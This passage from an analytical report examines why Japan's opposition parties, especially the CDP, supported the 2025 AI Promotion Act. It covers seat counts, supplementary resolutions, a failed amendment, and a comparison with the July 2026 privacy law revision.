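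| Sanseito and the Conservative Party | Not named | Not opposed | No such groups |
| Okinawa no Kaze | No such group | No such group | Not opposed |
| NHK Party | No such group | No such group | Against |
| Members outside any group | Not named | Not opposed | Against |

"Not opposed" means the CDP's list does not show the group as opposing the bill. A group that stayed away from the vote would also be marked "not opposed", but the DPP and the smaller groups most likely voted yes. The list leaves out committee votes, so it does not show how the parties split in the upper house committee on 27 May.

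None of these sources gives a vote count. The lower house probably did not take one, because it normally decides ordinary bills by asking supporters to stand.

### Whether the government needed the CDP

The LDP and Komeito lost their lower house majority in the October 2024 election. They won 215 of the 465 seats, 18 short of a majority. The CDP won 148, Ishin 38 and the DPP 28. The coalition could therefore pass a government bill with the support of either Ishin (253 votes in total) or the DPP (243). The shortfall may have been slightly smaller than 18, because the LDP's parliamentary group also took in some independents.

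The CDP could not have defeated the AI bill unless both Ishin and the DPP also voted against it. Together with the JCP and Reiwa, the three parties would have had 231 votes, and the result would still have depended on 19 independents and members of very small parties. Ishin had already backed the bill in committee, so a CDP vote against it would almost certainly not have changed the result.

The government did not need opposition votes in the upper house, where the coalition held about 140 of the 248 seats until it lost its majority in the July 2025 election.

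The government's weakness explains why it needed some opposition support in April, but not why it got so much. The CDP could have voted no to record its objections, and the bill would still have passed.

### The CDP's reasons

In the two paragraphs on the bill in its Diet report, the CDP explains its vote by noting that it had a supplementary resolution attached on the gaps it saw. This is the only documented reason for any opposition party's support. The CDP does not explain there why a non-binding resolution was enough.

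The CDP usually voted for government bills, which partly explains the AI bill's broad support. The appendix lists 59 government bills for the ordinary session of 2025, and the Diet voted on 58 of them. The CDP supported 52 and opposed six. The JCP and Reiwa were also the only lower-house opponents of 11 other bills, on subjects including forestry, court staffing and workplace safety. The broad vote for the AI bill was thus fairly ordinary and does not indicate a special consensus about AI.

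Reiwa's reasons for opposing the bill are unclear. According to the same list, it opposed 43 of the 58 bills in the lower house, so its vote against this one is weak evidence of any particular view on AI. The JCP opposed 33, but it had given a specific objection about military use.

Resolutions were routine too. Lower house committees attached them to 53 of the 58 bills, including four of the six that the CDP opposed. A bill evidently could get a resolution without the CDP's vote, though the party's requests might have fared worse if it had announced that it would vote no. The AI resolution was therefore at most a modest concession in exchange for the party's support.

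That spring the CDP voted against the bill reorganising the Science Council, Japan's national academy of scholars, because it thought the bill would damage the academy's independence. It did so even though committees in both houses attached resolutions to that bill too. Its complaint about the AI bill was that useful measures were missing. A party can more easily accept a promise to deal with an omission later than a promise to limit harm that a law itself will do. The CDP did not give this explanation, but it is consistent with both votes.

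### The amendment that failed

On 18 April, the CDP and Yushi no Kai jointly proposed an amendment to the AI bill that would have replaced "the people's responsibility" with "the people's effort". The committee rejected it. The amendment's submission date is further evidence that the committee voted on the bill that day.

The Act assigns responsibilities to the state, local governments, research institutions, businesses and the people, according to the Cabinet Office's outline. The CDP presumably disliked giving ordinary citizens a responsibility to support the government's AI policy. But Article 8 already asked citizens only to "endeavor" to cooperate, so the amendment would have softened the word "responsibility" without changing the obligation much. The amendment did not address human-centred AI or deepfake pornography, the two gaps the party singled out in its report.

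Like most CDP amendments without LDP co-sponsorship that session, the AI amendment failed. The CDP proposed 24 amendments to government bills. Ten passed, committees rejected eleven and the party withdrew three. The LDP co-sponsored none of the fourteen that were rejected or withdrawn, and all of those that passed except one to a bill on rebuilding old apartment blocks. Only the CDP and Yushi no Kai backed the AI amendment. Some other opposition members probably voted against it along with the coalition, because committee seats roughly follow party strength and the coalition had no majority in the house.

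The most useful comparison is with a cyber defence bill that went through the same committee two weeks earlier. Critics feared that it would let the government intrude on private communications. The CDP negotiated an amendment that the LDP, Komeito, Ishin, the DPP and Yushi no Kai all co-sponsored. It added three things to the law:

- a statement that the government must not unduly restrict the secrecy of communications, which the constitution protects
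- a requirement for an independent body to report to the Diet on matters such as how much communications data the government had obtained
- a review after three years

As with the AI bill, the government did not need the CDP's votes to pass that bill, because Ishin and the DPP also supported it. It still agreed to change the text. The CDP could therefore win binding changes in this committee even when it could not block a bill, at least on a subject where it had a strong constitutional argument.

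The party seems to have tried less hard on AI. Its report has a chapter on 14 priority bills and issues, including pensions, petrol tax, married couples' surnames, cyber defence and the Science Council, but not the AI bill. The report lists only formal amendments, though, so the party may have privately asked for more and been refused.

The clearest example of a concession the CDP might have won is a deadline for reviewing the Act. Besides the cyber defence amendment, the LDP co-sponsored CDP amendments that brought forward the reviews of a whistleblower law and a payments law from five years to three. A three-year limit for the AI Act would have been a small request by the standards of that session, but the CDP did not formally propose a deadline, and the Act's review clause has none. The omission did little harm because the government began a review after about 16 months.

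Settling for a resolution on human-centred AI and deepfake pornography had a larger drawback, because the lower house committee's requests on both subjects are not binding. A provision in the bill on deepfake pornography, for example, could have required the government to report each year on whether existing laws were protecting victims.

### Other reasons for the broad support

The CDP, at least, shared the worry that Japan was falling behind in AI. Its report gives the same two reasons as the government's summary slide, but puts public unease before Japan's lag. Ishin and the DPP may well have shared this worry, but their votes are the only evidence.

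The bill's light regulation probably mattered more, though this too is an inference. It imposed no duties on companies that officials could enforce, and it removed no existing legal protections from individuals. Parties that wanted faster adoption of AI could support the bill without accepting much regulation, while those that wanted stronger rules could treat it as a first step.

The Act's lack of firm rules could also have been a reason to vote no. A party convinced that AI needed such rules might have considered a law without them worse than no law if it let the government say it had dealt with the problem. The CDP apparently judged that a weak framework was better than waiting, and the draft amendment of November 2026 gives that judgment some support. But the government could also have introduced penalties in a new law, so the case for passing a weak law first isn't proved.

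Public demand for regulation is a weaker explanation. The survey on the government's slide might have made a party nervous about opposing the country's first AI law shortly before an election, but opponents of the bill could have cited it just as easily. The CDP did not mention the survey in its report, and it campaigned mainly on rising prices in the July 2025 election. AI was probably too minor an issue for the parties to expect many votes from supporting or opposing the bill.

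The CDP's position also has a broader political explanation. The party had told voters that it would use the government's minority position to negotiate policy openly, and it presented itself as a responsible party preparing to govern. Supporting most government bills while asking for changes fitted that image. The party describes this strategy in its report but does not connect it to the AI bill.

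### The privacy vote of July 2026

A vote on personal data the following year helps show how far the agreement went. On 10 July 2026 the upper house passed a revision of the personal information protection law. According to Jiji Press, the revision lets businesses and others collect personal data and share it with one another without the individuals' consent, but solely for statistical analysis or AI development. An online shop could presumably give its customers' purchase records to a company training a model without asking the customers. The revision also strengthens safeguards against misuse, and the government will set the detailed rules in regulations and guidelines.

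The aim was much the same as that of the AI Promotion Act, to make Japan more competitive in AI. The votes were quite different:

| Party | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Privacy revision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LDP | For | For |
| DPP | For | For |
| CDP | For | Against |
| Komeito | For | Against |
| JCP | Against | Against |

Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, also supported the revision, and Sanseito opposed it. The parties that voted no argued that the government had not dispelled concerns that the change could disadvantage the public.

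Komeito's change of position is hard to interpret. It was in government when it voted for the AI bill, but it left the coalition in October 2025, when Ishin took its place, and was in opposition by July 2026. It may have disliked the loss of consent, or it may simply have been freer to vote against the LDP.

The CDP is a better test because it was in opposition both times. It most likely voted differently because the revision removed the need for people's consent to the use of their data in certain cases and offered other safeguards in exchange, while the 2025 Act had left their control over their data unchanged. In 2025, the CDP had been willing to leave the details of AI policy to later government guidelines. It was less willing to do so once those details would determine how well the new safeguards worked.

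The CDP's record in 2025 supports this reading. In the same session as the AI bill, the party helped amend a bill on digital evidence in criminal cases. The original bill would have let investigators order communications companies to hand over data such as emails and keep the order secret. Under the amendment, each secrecy order could last at most a year, and investigators had to take particular care not to collect personal information unrelated to the case. Together with the cyber defence amendment, this suggests that the party already cared a good deal about personal data before the 2026 vote, and that the AI bill avoided a fight partly because it did not address the subject.

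Support for the 2025 Act was therefore real but limited. The CDP agreed with the government that Japan should promote AI, and it accepted a law that postponed most decisions about who would bear the burdens. But it voted against the government's proposal that individuals give up some control over their data for AI development. One vote does not show that the CDP would oppose every such trade-off, and stronger safeguards might have softened its opposition. The DPP supported both laws, which makes it the more dependable opposition vote for promoting AI.
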